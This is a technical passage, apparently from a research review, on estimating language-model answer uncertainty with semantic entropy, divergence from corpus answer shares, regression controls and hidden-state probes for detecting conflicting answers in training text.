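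If the model's token probabilities are available, the researcher can give the model the question followed by one candidate answer and multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The researcher then repeats this for every alias of the answer and adds the results to get the candidate's probability. Each product should include the probability that the answer ends after its last token, because "George Washington" is also the beginning of "George Washington Carver".

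Suppose this gives 0.34 for 1887, 0.048 for 1889 and 0.012 for 1890. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives a model answer distribution of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, with an entropy of 0.498 nats. The remaining 0.60 went to other continuations, such as "the late 1880s" or a year that no document gives. A model that assigns little total probability to the three listed years could have the same three shares as one that assigns them nearly all of it, so the researcher should report the unlisted probability too.

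Some confidence scores divide the log-probability of an answer by its number of tokens, so that long answers don't look uncertain just because they are long. These scores can rank answers, but they don't add up to 1, so they can't be used as a distribution.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

The alternative is to ask the model the same question many times, group the replies by meaning, and match each group to a candidate answer. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" would go in the same group. This method works with models that return only text, and it includes wordings that nobody listed in advance. The entropy of the distribution over groups is called semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023.

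Semantic entropy covers all the model's answers, including years with no support in the corpus, while the entropy over the listed candidates leaves those years out. If semantic entropy is much higher, the model is probably guessing.

As before, small samples bias the entropy estimate downward. With three answers, the estimate is too low by about 0.03 nats on average with 30 samples and about 0.10 nats with 10. An estimate from 10 samples also can't exceed $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ nats.

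Published values of semantic entropy are not always comparable, because researchers use different formulas. Marjanović and colleagues add up the raw probabilities of the sampled answers in each group $g$ and average the negative logarithms over the $V$ groups:

$$-\frac1V\sum_{g}\log P(g).$$

This formula gives every group equal weight, however improbable, and the probabilities needn't add up to 1. For the bridge example, it gives 2.85 instead of 0.498. The reported averages run from about 10 to 19 with ten samples per question, far above the 2.30 limit. A researcher can use these values to rank questions but can't compare them directly with a corpus entropy in nats.

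Tomov and colleagues weight each sampled answer by its probability before normalising the groups. Taken literally, their formula counts probability twice, because a likely answer appears more often in the sample and also gets more weight each time. For a model that had learned the corrected bridge shares of 0.76, 0.21 and 0.03 exactly, the formula would give about 0.93, 0.07 and 0.001, and the entropy would fall from 0.64 to 0.27. Counting the samples without weights avoids this, as does removing duplicate strings before weighting. If their program kept the duplicates, their models were less certain than the reported entropies suggest.

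### Temperature, wording and refusals

Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more or less random. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. $T=1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, and $T=0.5$ squares them before rescaling. If each year is a single token, the model that had learned the bridge shares exactly would again appear to have an entropy of 0.27 at $T=0.5$.

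Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches 0.9, and discards the rest. The combined probability of 1887 and 1889 exceeds 0.9, so 1890 would never appear.

Tomov and colleagues used each model's default settings because they wanted to test the models as people use them. Sampling at $T=1$ with no truncation is better for comparing a model with a corpus, because the training loss is computed from those probabilities.

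The wording of a prompt can also hide conflict. If a model always gives 1887 after guidebook prose and 1889 after railway prose, each prompt alone gives an entropy of 0, but the average of the two distributions has an entropy of 0.69. Researchers should therefore use several wordings and report both the entropy of the averaged distribution and the mean entropy of the separate distributions. The difference between the two measures how much the answer depends on wording.

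Refusals need their own category. If a model replies "I don't know" half the time and otherwise answers in the proportions 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, dropping the refusals leaves the entropy at 0.498 and hides how often the model refuses. In *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), three instruction-tuned models never refused an answerable question, and they asked for clarification on only 0% to 3.5% of questions that were too vague to answer. But the models were prompted to give a short answer and nothing else, which may have discouraged both refusals and requests for clarification.

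### Post-training

Instruction tuning can remove most of a model's uncertainty without making it more accurate. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruction-tuned models fell to zero on most questions, even those with several correct answers, and that their answer distributions were further from the Wikipedia shares than those of the base models. Some of that difference could come from the prompts, since the base models were given four example questions with answers and the tuned models a one-line instruction.

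*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because its Dolly models are Pythia models with added instruction tuning. The models classified scientific sentences as stating a direct causal link, a conditional causal link, a correlation or no relationship. Pythia-12B had an average entropy of 1.32 nats, close to the four-option maximum of 1.39, and was right 23.1% of the time. Dolly-12B was much more confident, with an average entropy of 0.53 nats, but its accuracy of 21.2% was no better than guessing.

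Base models are the right models to compare with the pretraining corpus, because low entropy in a tuned model may come from the tuning rather than the corpus.

### Two different comparisons

Spearman's rank correlation can show whether corpus entropy and model entropy rise together across many questions. It ranks the questions by each entropy and measures how well the two rankings match. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The relationship does not need to be linear.

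The other comparison asks whether the two distributions agree on each question. For the bridge, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the corpus to the model is

$$0.76\log\frac{0.76}{0.85}+0.21\log\frac{0.21}{0.12}+0.03\log\frac{0.03}{0.03}\approx 0.033 \text{ nats},$$

using unrounded corpus shares. The corpus entropy is 0.637 and the model's is 0.498, so the model is somewhat more certain than the text. To judge whether 0.033 is small, it helps to have a baseline. A model that gave each year a third would have a divergence of 0.46. At the other end, a model that had matched the corpus exactly would show a divergence of roughly 0.03 by chance if the researcher estimated its shares from 30 samples.

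Either comparison can succeed while the other fails. Suppose the model swaps the shares of 1887 and 1889. Its entropy is still 0.637, the same as the corpus's, but the divergence is 0.70. A model that had learned every distribution but was always overconfident to the same degree could also have entropies that correlate closely with the corpus's, even though none of its distributions matched. A correlation between entropies therefore isn't enough to show that the model reproduces the corpus answers.

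The divergence also depends on how unlisted answers are treated. If their 0.60 of the probability stays in the calculation, the model's shares are again 0.34, 0.048 and 0.012, and the divergence rises from 0.033 to 0.95. Both figures are valid. The lower one measures how closely the model's balance among the listed answers matches the corpus, and the higher one also penalizes the probability the model gives to unlisted answers.

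Tomov and colleagues include the unlisted answers. They also assign a probability of 0.01 to any corpus answer that the model never gave, since a zero would make the divergence infinite. An answer with a corpus share of 0.3 that is missing from the samples adds $0.3\log 30\approx1.02$ nats by itself. A large divergence in their data may therefore mean that the model missed or invented an answer, rather than that it gave the corpus answers in the wrong proportions.

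### Why entropy tracks error when one answer is right

Researchers often use a model's output entropy to predict its mistakes. Tomov and colleagues explain when this should work. They define a model's error on a question, which they call epistemic uncertainty, as the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ between the true answer distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$.

If only one answer is right, $p$ gives it a probability of 1, and the divergence reduces to

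$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = -\log q(\text{correct answer}).$$

High entropy then guarantees a sizeable error. A model can't have high entropy and also give one answer nearly all the probability. With $K$ answers, of which the most likely has probability $\alpha$, the entropy can be at most

$$-\alpha\log\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{K-1}.$$

With three years and an entropy of at least 0.9, $\alpha$ is at most about 0.64. Even if $\alpha$ belongs to the correct year, the error is at least $-\log 0.64\approx0.44$.

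Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is at most 0.2, one answer must have a probability of at least about 0.95. If that answer is right, the error is at most 0.05 nats. If it's wrong, the right answer has at most 0.05 of the probability and the error is at least 3.0. Entropy can't distinguish these cases, but a model with a low average error cannot make many such expensive mistakes. Suppose the average error is 0.3 and the model has low entropy on 80% of questions. The fraction of those confident answers that are wrong is then at most

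$$\frac{0.3}{3.0\times0.8}=12.5\%.$$

The same argument extends to ensembles, which combine several models. Their usual measure of uncertainty is mutual information, the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual models' distributions. Mutual information is high when the models are confident but disagree. Because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average distribution, a high value also implies high error when only one answer is right.

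### Why it stops when several answers are right

These guarantees depend on $p$ giving all its probability to one answer. If a model gives the three years probabilities of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, and those are also the true shares, the error is 0. If the only true answer is 1890, the error is $-\log0.03\approx3.5$. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no score computed from it can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that, for any output distribution, one possible $p$ makes the error 0 and another makes it at least $\log K$.

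Ensembles have the same problem. Suppose three models each assign probability 1 to a different year. Their mutual information is $\log3\approx1.10$, the maximum. But if the true distribution is an even split across those years, the average of the three models is exactly right.

Knowing how ambiguous the question is would partly solve this. If a researcher knew that the true answers were almost evenly split, low model entropy would be the warning sign, because a confident model would have to be wrong about the split. The difficulty is that one seldom knows this in advance. (A corpus answer entropy is an attempt to find out.)

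The proof is about what a single output can guarantee. Entropy could still correlate with error across the questions people really ask, but this needs testing. The proof is also compatible with a link between corpus entropy and model entropy. A model that matched every corpus distribution would have no error, and its entropy would equal the corpus entropy on every question. The more closely a model's entropy follows genuine variety in the answers, the less useful it is for detecting error.

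### Tests of three kinds of estimator

Tomov and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They used TriviaQA, whose questions they treat as having one answer each, and their own MAQA* and AmbigQA*, which include answer shares from Wikipedia. For each estimator they calculated a concordance score, the probability that it ranks a question with a larger error above one with a smaller error. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

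| Estimator | What it uses | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of sampled answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Maximum sentence probability | Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | Answer probabilities weighted by relevance | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | Change after a suggested answer in the prompt | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
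| Mutual information | Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | Hidden state before the answer | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network | Hidden state before the answer | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

*Lowest and highest score across models. For mutual information, the three base models form one ensemble and the three instruction-tuned models form another, so each range consists of two scores.*

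All the estimators did much worse when several answers were correct. Mutual information fell the most, from the most consistent results on TriviaQA to chance level on MAQA*. Iterative prompting did no better, although it was designed for questions with several answers. The last two estimators learn from hidden states to predict the model's error, which is a different target from the spread of answers in the corpus. The paper gives no theoretical explanation for their drop in performance.

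Uncertainty estimators are close to random on MAQA*, but they retain some signal on AmbigQA*, where many questions have one dominant answer and so resemble the single-answer case. In a test of whether the error exceeded $\log 1.5$, semantic entropy in the base Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.78 on AmbigQA* and 0.54 on MAQA*. The estimators' performance also fell steadily as the entropy of the true answers rose. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimators assigned lower uncertainty to answers with larger errors, as the theory predicts.

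The effect of model size supports this explanation. On MAQA*, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.69 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma to 0.52 for the 27-billion-parameter one, while on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Small models often haven't learned any of the answers and produce scattered outputs, so high entropy still indicates missing knowledge. A large model has learned more of the answers, so its remaining entropy is more likely to reflect real variety among them.

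The poor results do not seem to come from errors in the Wikipedia counts. Using RedPajama or the Pile instead gave semantic entropy scores of 0.53 to 0.55 on MAQA* and 0.60 to 0.65 on AmbigQA*. Modeling uncertainty in the counts with a Dirichlet distribution lowered the scores further, to 0.50 and 0.56 in the version that gave the counts the least weight.

### Predicting whether an answer is acceptable

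Other researchers compare a model's uncertainty with the correctness of its answers instead of with an answer distribution. They count any answer on an approved list as correct, so a model can heavily favour one of those answers without penalty.

Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions from MAQA. Each set has a question with one correct answer, a question with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and an ambiguous question that lacks a necessary detail. They scored each uncertainty measure by its prediction–rejection ratio. To calculate it, they discarded the answers the measure rated most uncertain and recorded how accurate the rest were. A score of 1 means the measure did as well as discarding the wrong answers first, and 0 means it did no better than discarding answers at random.

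| Model (instruction-tuned) | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

*Prediction–rejection ratio of semantic entropy.*

They conclude that existing measures perform worse when a question has several answers or lacks detail. Having several correct answers made a clear difference to semantic entropy only in Gemma. Other measures were more sensitive. For example, semantic density, which measures how close the sampled answers are in meaning to the model's main answer, fell from 0.74 to 0.53 in Llama.

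Unlike the other columns, the last column mostly shows whether a measure assigns more uncertainty to ambiguous questions than to clear ones that the model answered correctly. A reply to an ambiguous question counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The models almost never did, so nearly every ambiguous question counted as an error. Asking Qwen to state the probability that its answer was right scored 0.56 in this column, better than semantic entropy.

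In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) report that a model's uncertainty predicts its errors better on unambiguous questions. To improve the predictions, they trained one small network on ambiguous questions and another on unambiguous ones, then combined the two according to how ambiguous each question was. With semantic entropy as the input, this raised the prediction–rejection ratio for Qwen3-14B from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA.

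Oddly, those gains came from ambiguity labels predicted by a classifier. The reference labels raised the scores only to 0.47 and 0.67. The researchers suggest that the classifier's graded predictions are more useful than yes-or-no labels, but it seems at least as likely that the predictions carry other information about errors. With iterative prompting on TriviaQA, the predicted labels raised the ratio from 0.20 to 0.57, while the reference labels left it at 0.20. When the networks already had all six uncertainty measures, predicted ambiguity added only 0.01 to 0.02 on these two datasets.

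One of their datasets, NCQA, concerns conflicting evidence, which is closer to conflict in a corpus. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The reference labels raised the ratio there to about 0.97, but only because both "yes" and "no" counted as correct on disputed questions, so knowing that a question was disputed was enough to know that the model's answer was correct. Semantic entropy in Llama 3.1 8B separated disputed from settled questions with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. On AmbigQA, it separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.54. NCQA has only about a hundred test questions, but neither result suggests that a model's entropy alone detects disagreement well.

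### Edits and phrase counts as substitutes for conflict

In 2024, Marjanović and colleagues made an early attempt to relate a model's uncertainty to real conflicts over facts. They used the number of edits to a fact in Wikidata as a proxy for conflict, and compared 2,500 unedited facts with 2,495 that editors had changed and 694 disputed ones. If conflict in the training text raises semantic entropy, entropy should be lowest for the unedited facts.

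The results were inconsistent across models. Average semantic entropy for unedited, edited and disputed facts was 17.7, 17.4 and 19.0 in Llama-2; 11.5, 11.7 and 12.4 in Mistral; and 10.4, 11.1 and 10.4 in Qwen2. These values come from the formula that gives every group equal weight, so they can only be compared within a model. Among the edited facts, semantic entropy followed neither the number of edits nor the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

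This is weak evidence against a link, because the models answered only 7% to 13% of the questions about unedited and edited facts correctly without help from a passage in the prompt. Accuracy that low could easily have hidden any effect of conflict. An edit count also doesn't show how many different values a fact has had or how often each appears in the training text. Ten edits might alternate between two values or introduce ten different ones.

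When the prompt contained a passage with a different answer, the model's answers changed less for facts with more edits (correlation −0.27). The change in answers had a correlation of 0.10 with popularity and 0.003 with semantic entropy, so semantic entropy did not measure whatever makes often-edited facts hard to override.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether the frequency of a question's wording in a model's training corpus predicts wrong answers. They counted how often each sequence of one to five tokens in a question occurred in RedPajama, the corpus used to train the RedPajama-INCITE models they tested. On questions without a supporting passage, the counts predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.6. The model's probability for its own answer was a better predictor.

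Adding counts to that probability improved a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The larger gain is hard to interpret because the expanded classifier also received the model's probability for the question itself, and results on NQ-Open varied widely between runs. Some of the signal from token counts came from formatting errors, such as replies containing only "Q:".

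These counts also measure how familiar a question's wording is, not how support is divided among its answers. A phrase such as "the Aldermoor Bridge opened" could occur a thousand times whether or not the documents agree on the year. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues show that exposure alone may be a weak predictor of a model's accuracy or uncertainty. For models trained on the Pile, accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between sentences from that corpus and newer ones, and the base models' entropies were near the maximum for both. However, the task was to classify a claim, so a model could have memorised the sentence and still failed.

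### Why the findings seem to disagree

Yang and colleagues, who created MAQA, asked models for the whole list of answers and reported that entropy remained a robust sign of model uncertainty on questions with several answers. Tomov and colleagues used questions from the same source but asked for one answer and compared the model's probabilities with the Wikipedia shares. They found entropy close to useless as a sign of model uncertainty.

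A similar difference explains why semantic entropy looks better in the work of Goloburda and colleagues. Suppose a model always names Elsa when asked for one princess in *Frozen*, so its entropy is 0. Goloburda and colleagues would count every answer as correct, and the low entropy would correctly indicate low error. Tomov and colleagues would assign the same model a large error because Wikipedia gives Anna a third of the support, so the low entropy would be misleading.

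| Study | What it compared with uncertainty | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tomov and colleagues | Divergence from Wikipedia answer shares | False answers that the corpus supports |
| Goloburda and colleagues | Whether the answer is acceptable | The balance between acceptable answers |
| Staliūnaitė and colleagues | Errors on ambiguous and clear questions | Support counts |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Wikidata edits and page views | The training text |
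| Zhang and colleagues | Frequency of token sequences | Which answer the text supports |
| Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues | Presence of a sentence in the corpus | Competing answers |

None of these studies correlates a model's entropy with the entropy of contradictory answers in its own training corpus. They show that several easier substitutes for this test don't establish whether the two are correlated.

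### Controlling for other explanations

Anyone who calculates that correlation will need to account for other factors that affect it, most obviously total support. Facts that appear in little text tend to have a corpus entropy of 0, but the model's uncertainty about them is likely to be high. Text about widely discussed facts contains more errors and disputes, even though the model may have little uncertainty about them. Both patterns lower the correlation and could hide a real effect of conflict.

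Mixing question types can create a misleading correlation between corpus entropy and model entropy. Suppose date questions all have a corpus entropy near 0.8 and a model entropy near 1.2, while questions about capital cities have values near 0.1 and 0.2. The pooled questions show a strong correlation, even if corpus entropy doesn't predict model entropy within either type. Dates may be harder for models for reasons unrelated to disagreement in the text.

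A regression can estimate the link while holding these factors constant:

$$H_{\text{model}} = b_0 + b_1H_{\text{corpus}} + b_2\log N + b_3\log V + c_{\text{type}} + \varepsilon .$$

Here $N$ is total support, $V$ is the number of page views for the subject (a measure of its popularity), $c_{\text{type}}$ is a separate constant for each type of question, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The coefficient of interest is $b_1$. $V$ is worth including as well as $N$ because searches miss passages, and page views may capture some of the missing exposure. $N$ and $V$ are closely related, so the researcher should also report $b_1$ with each one left out. The number of candidate answers and their length in tokens are also worth adding, since both can affect the model's entropy.

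The analysis should not control for whether the model answered correctly. If conflicting text makes a model both uncertain and wrong, comparing only questions with the same outcome removes part of the effect being studied.

Matching is easier to check by eye. The researcher pairs the Aldermoor Bridge with another bridge that has about 100 documents and a similar number of page views, but whose documents all give the same opening year. If conflict matters, the model should usually have higher entropy for the bridge with conflicting documents in such pairs. Matching also avoids assuming that total support has a linear effect on entropy.

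Questions about the same subject are not independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling subjects rather than single questions. Another useful test is whether adding corpus entropy to the controls improves predictions on new questions. The versions with and without corpus entropy must be otherwise identical, or the result will have the same ambiguity as the classifiers of Zhang and colleagues.

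### What a correlation cannot establish

Even a strong link with all these controls would not show that the corpus caused the model's uncertainty, because something else could cause both the conflicting answers in the corpus and the uncertainty. If the records of a bridge's construction burned, for example, writers might disagree about its date, and the model might also have few related details from which to learn it. An unclear question could also lead to varied answers in both the documents and the model's replies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their own results as correlational.

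Testing a second model that did not train on the corpus is a partial check. If its entropy correlates just as strongly with the corpus measure, the correlation probably comes from the questions or from text that the two training sets share. Large corpora overlap so much that this test will rarely be decisive. Stronger evidence requires training otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in how many documents give each answer.

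## Training a probe to estimate the corpus measure

A researcher can train a probe on a model's hidden states to predict a question's corpus answer entropy. The model's answers alone cannot determine this entropy, because training on an even split, a lopsided one or full agreement could produce the same answer distribution. Hidden states may contain information that the answers leave out. If the probe works on new questions, researchers can use it to estimate how divided the corpus is on them without searching the corpus.

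Published studies have come close to this but have not quite done it. Tomov and colleagues had an answer distribution for every question and trained probes on hidden states, but those probes predicted the model's error instead of the entropy of the answer distribution. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) worked with the entropy of the same distributions, but its inputs came from a small, separate text encoder. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have tested for other targets, but it is not yet known whether the combination works for corpus conflict.

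### Recording the hidden states

The researcher gives the base model a prompt such as "Question: In what year did the Aldermoor Bridge open? Answer:" and records the last token's hidden state at every layer. At that point, the model has processed the whole question but has not generated any of the answer. If the researcher recorded the hidden states after the model generated "1887", they would also depend on that year, and a probe could respond to how plausible 1887 is rather than to how much the answers in the corpus conflict. The procedure needs only one forward pass because it involves no sampling.

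Tomov and colleagues used the same token. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) offers some support for this choice, because its probes could predict a model's semantic entropy from the last input token alone. The last token of the subject's name is another option, but its vector depends only on the text up to that token. In "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in", for example, the vector for "Bridge" cannot reflect that the question is about the opening.

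The best layer is harder to predict. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. The most reliable layers were between halfway and three quarters of the way through the model. In Mistral-7B, layer 17 of 32 had the highest average accuracy. The useful layers for conflict may come later. When Pham and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on conflicting biographies, the logit lens showed a difference from the clean version only at layer 40 of 48.

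The safest course is to train one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on validation questions, as *Inside-Out* (2025) did for probes that predict whether a given answer is correct. The validation questions must be separate from the test questions, because choosing a layer by its test score inflates that score. If 32 useless probes each labelled 100 test questions with a 50% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. Cohen and colleagues report the best layer for each dataset and describe only a training and a test split, so their scores may be somewhat too high.

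### The two objectives

Let $h_i$ be the vector for question $i$ at one layer, $H_i$ the corpus answer entropy of that question, and $n$ the number of training questions. The researcher first rescales each coordinate of the vectors to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training questions. The probe's prediction is $w^\top h_i + b$, and ridge regression finds the weights $w$ and intercept $b$ that minimise

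$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(H_i - w^\top h_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the average squared error, and the second penalises large weights. The penalty is essential because the vectors often have more coordinates than there are questions. With 4,096 coordinates and 2,000 questions, a probe trained without the penalty could fit every training entropy exactly, even if the entropies were shuffled among the questions.

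Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$w = (X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y ,$$

where each row of $X$ is one rescaled vector and $y$ contains the entropies minus their mean. If there were only one coordinate and its covariance with the entropy were 0.2, the weight would be $0.2/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.2 without a penalty and 0.1 with $\lambda=1$. A larger $\lambda$ thus pulls every prediction towards the average entropy. The researcher tries values over several powers of ten and chooses among them on the validation questions, together with the layer.

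Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label instead. Let $y_i$ now be 1 if the entropy of question $i$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With $z_i = w^\top h_i + b$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-y_i\log\sigma(z_i) - (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

A threshold of 0.5 nats corresponds to an 80–20 split between two answers. The bridge's corrected entropy of 0.64 would then count as high conflict. The researcher should fix the threshold before seeing any test results.

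Ridge regression seems the better main analysis, because the binary labels used for logistic regression discard information. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, entropies of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels, while 0.51 and 1.5 get the same one. Logistic regression is more suitable if most questions have an entropy of exactly 0 and a few have high entropy, since a linear prediction fits that pattern poorly. Leaving borderline questions out of the training set is harmless, but leaving them out of the test set overstates the probe's performance.

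Some target entropies are also less reliable than others. If the counts are samples, the sampling variance of the entropy is about 0.003 for counts of 60, 30 and 10, and about 0.03 for counts of 6, 3 and 1. If the probe's own errors are typically 0.3 nats, they add a variance of 0.09 to both questions, so the ideal weights differ by a factor of only 1.3, rather than the factor of ten that sampling variance alone would give. Weighting is therefore worthwhile only if the probe is very accurate or many questions rest on a few documents.

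### Splitting by entity and relation

All questions about one subject, under any of its names, should go into the same split. A random split would make the test too easy, because if one question about the Aldermoor Bridge is in the training set and a paraphrase is in the test set, the probe can score well just by identifying the bridge. *Inside-Out* filtered its data so that no fact in the training set overlapped with the test set. It trained on 500 questions from each of four relations (a relation is a type of fact, such as a person's birthplace), and 250 from each worked almost as well. Predicting corpus entropy may take more questions, because the probe in *Inside-Out* only had to predict "correct" or "incorrect".

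Even when the training and test questions have different subjects, a probe can use the type of question as a shortcut. If the corpus is more divided on dates than on capital cities, a probe that detects only whether a question asks for a date would rank most questions about unfamiliar bridges above most questions about unfamiliar countries. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They were predicting how often facts occur in a corpus, and facts of the same relation tend to have similar frequencies. They trained 24 versions of their predictor, each without one relation, and tested each version on the relation left out of its training.

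A study of conflict should report one result for new subjects in familiar relations and another for new relations. The second will probably be lower, and the gap roughly shows how much the probe gained from recognising the type of question. The rank correlation within each familiar relation is also informative. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar shortcut in probes that predict correctness. Early in a model's reasoning, the hidden states added little to comparisons across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty.

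That paper also used a method that suits small datasets. The researcher divides the questions into, say, five groups and trains five probes, leaving out a different group each time. Each probe then scores the questions it did not train on. The researcher has to choose the layer and penalty separately within each of the five training sets.

### Scores to report

A probe can rank examples well and still make large errors, so both rank correlation and error belong in the results. For example, if the true entropies are 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1 and the probe predicts 1.1, 1.6 and 2.1, the rank correlation is 1 but every prediction is 1 nat too high. The average error in nats is the easiest error measure to interpret. $R^2$ puts squared error on a common scale. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always predicting the test-set mean, and negative for anything worse.

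Probes can do much worse than always predicting the mean. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on hidden states predicted reducible loss, the part of a model's loss that a better model could avoid. For the largest model in each of four families, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.100, −0.083, −1.349 and −1.591. In the last case, its squared error was 2.6 times that of predicting the mean. A linear fit to the entropy of a single model's output, with only a slope and an intercept, had an $R^2$ between 0.096 and 0.265 on the same four models. The probes' $R^2$ values don't show whether they ranked the contexts badly or only got the scale wrong, but a rank correlation would.

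The last metric is AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks high-conflict questions above low-conflict ones. Each score needs a confidence interval because test sets in this area are small. With 100 independent questions, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.59.

### Why the target matters

A probe can use the same hidden states to predict conflict in the corpus, the model's semantic entropy or the correctness of its answer. These three targets can easily diverge. The following cases assume that 1887 is the bridge's true opening year.

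| Situation | Corpus answer entropy | Semantic entropy | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model has learned the corrected split exactly | 0.64 | 0.64 | Right |
| Instruction tuning has left only 1887 | 0.64 | 0 | Right |
| The corpus has one document on the bridge and the model guesses | 0 | High | Probably wrong |
| Every document gives 1889 and the model has learned it | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

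A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss the conflict in the second row and wrongly indicate one in the third. Marjanović and colleagues proposed semantic entropy as an estimator of intra-memory conflict, arguing that high-temperature sampling draws out the various answers a model has stored. Sampling also draws out guesses, so a probe trained on semantic entropy can mark a question as conflicted when the model is only guessing.

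*Semantic Entropy Probes* tested probes on questions with and without a supporting passage in the prompt. Without the passage, the probes mostly gave a probability of about 0.9 that semantic entropy was high. Adding the passage lowered that probability, as it should for a measure of the model's current uncertainty. A probe for corpus conflict should give the same estimate in both cases, because the passage doesn't change the training corpus. The paper also reports that probes trained directly on correctness predicted it better than the semantic entropy probes did when the training and test questions came from the same distribution.

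Tomov and colleagues trained their probes to predict yet another target, the model's error, which can be 0 no matter how divided the text is. The probes' weak scores on questions with several answers are therefore little evidence about whether a probe could recover corpus entropy. The researchers infer from these scores that hidden states, too, hold no information beyond the model's output distribution. That conclusion seems too broad, since the probes were trained for only one target.

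Running their experiment with corpus entropy as the target would take little extra work. Their data and code are public, and the data include answer counts from both the Pile and Wikipedia. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, so a researcher could record its hidden states for the 981 questions with Pile counts and fit the probe to the entropy of those counts. Because nearly all the listed answers are correct, the experiment would test for variety among correct answers more than for contradiction, but it would use counts from the model's own corpus, which the existing probes do not.

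Another direct way to test whether two targets are interchangeable is to train a probe on one and score it on the other. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict hallucinations, then scored them on whether a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned. The same test would work here. If a probe trained on semantic entropy predicts corpus entropy as well as one trained on the corpus counts, training on the counts has not improved the probe.

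### Several directions for uncertainty

Cohen and colleagues' work suggests that uncertainty may not be a single property of a model's hidden states. They trained logistic probes on nine models and 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, school science, mathematics and programming. Each probe's weights define a direction in hidden-state space. On TriviaQA, the probes' accuracy in predicting whether a model's answer was correct ranged from 0.69 to 0.78 across models.

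Probe directions learned from different datasets were nearly at right angles, and a probe trained on one dataset often performed close to chance on another. The exceptions were mainly among related datasets. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems worked well on others, and some probes for factual questions also worked on other datasets. The researchers conclude that models encode several types of uncertainty.

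If they are right, conflict in the training text might have a different direction from missing knowledge. But the evidence for separate types is mixed. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so near-right angles are expected by default. Two probes can also detect the same property through different, redundant coordinates. The poor transfer between datasets is better evidence, but the researchers measured it by accuracy, which can fall merely because the best cut-off differs between datasets. AUROC would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

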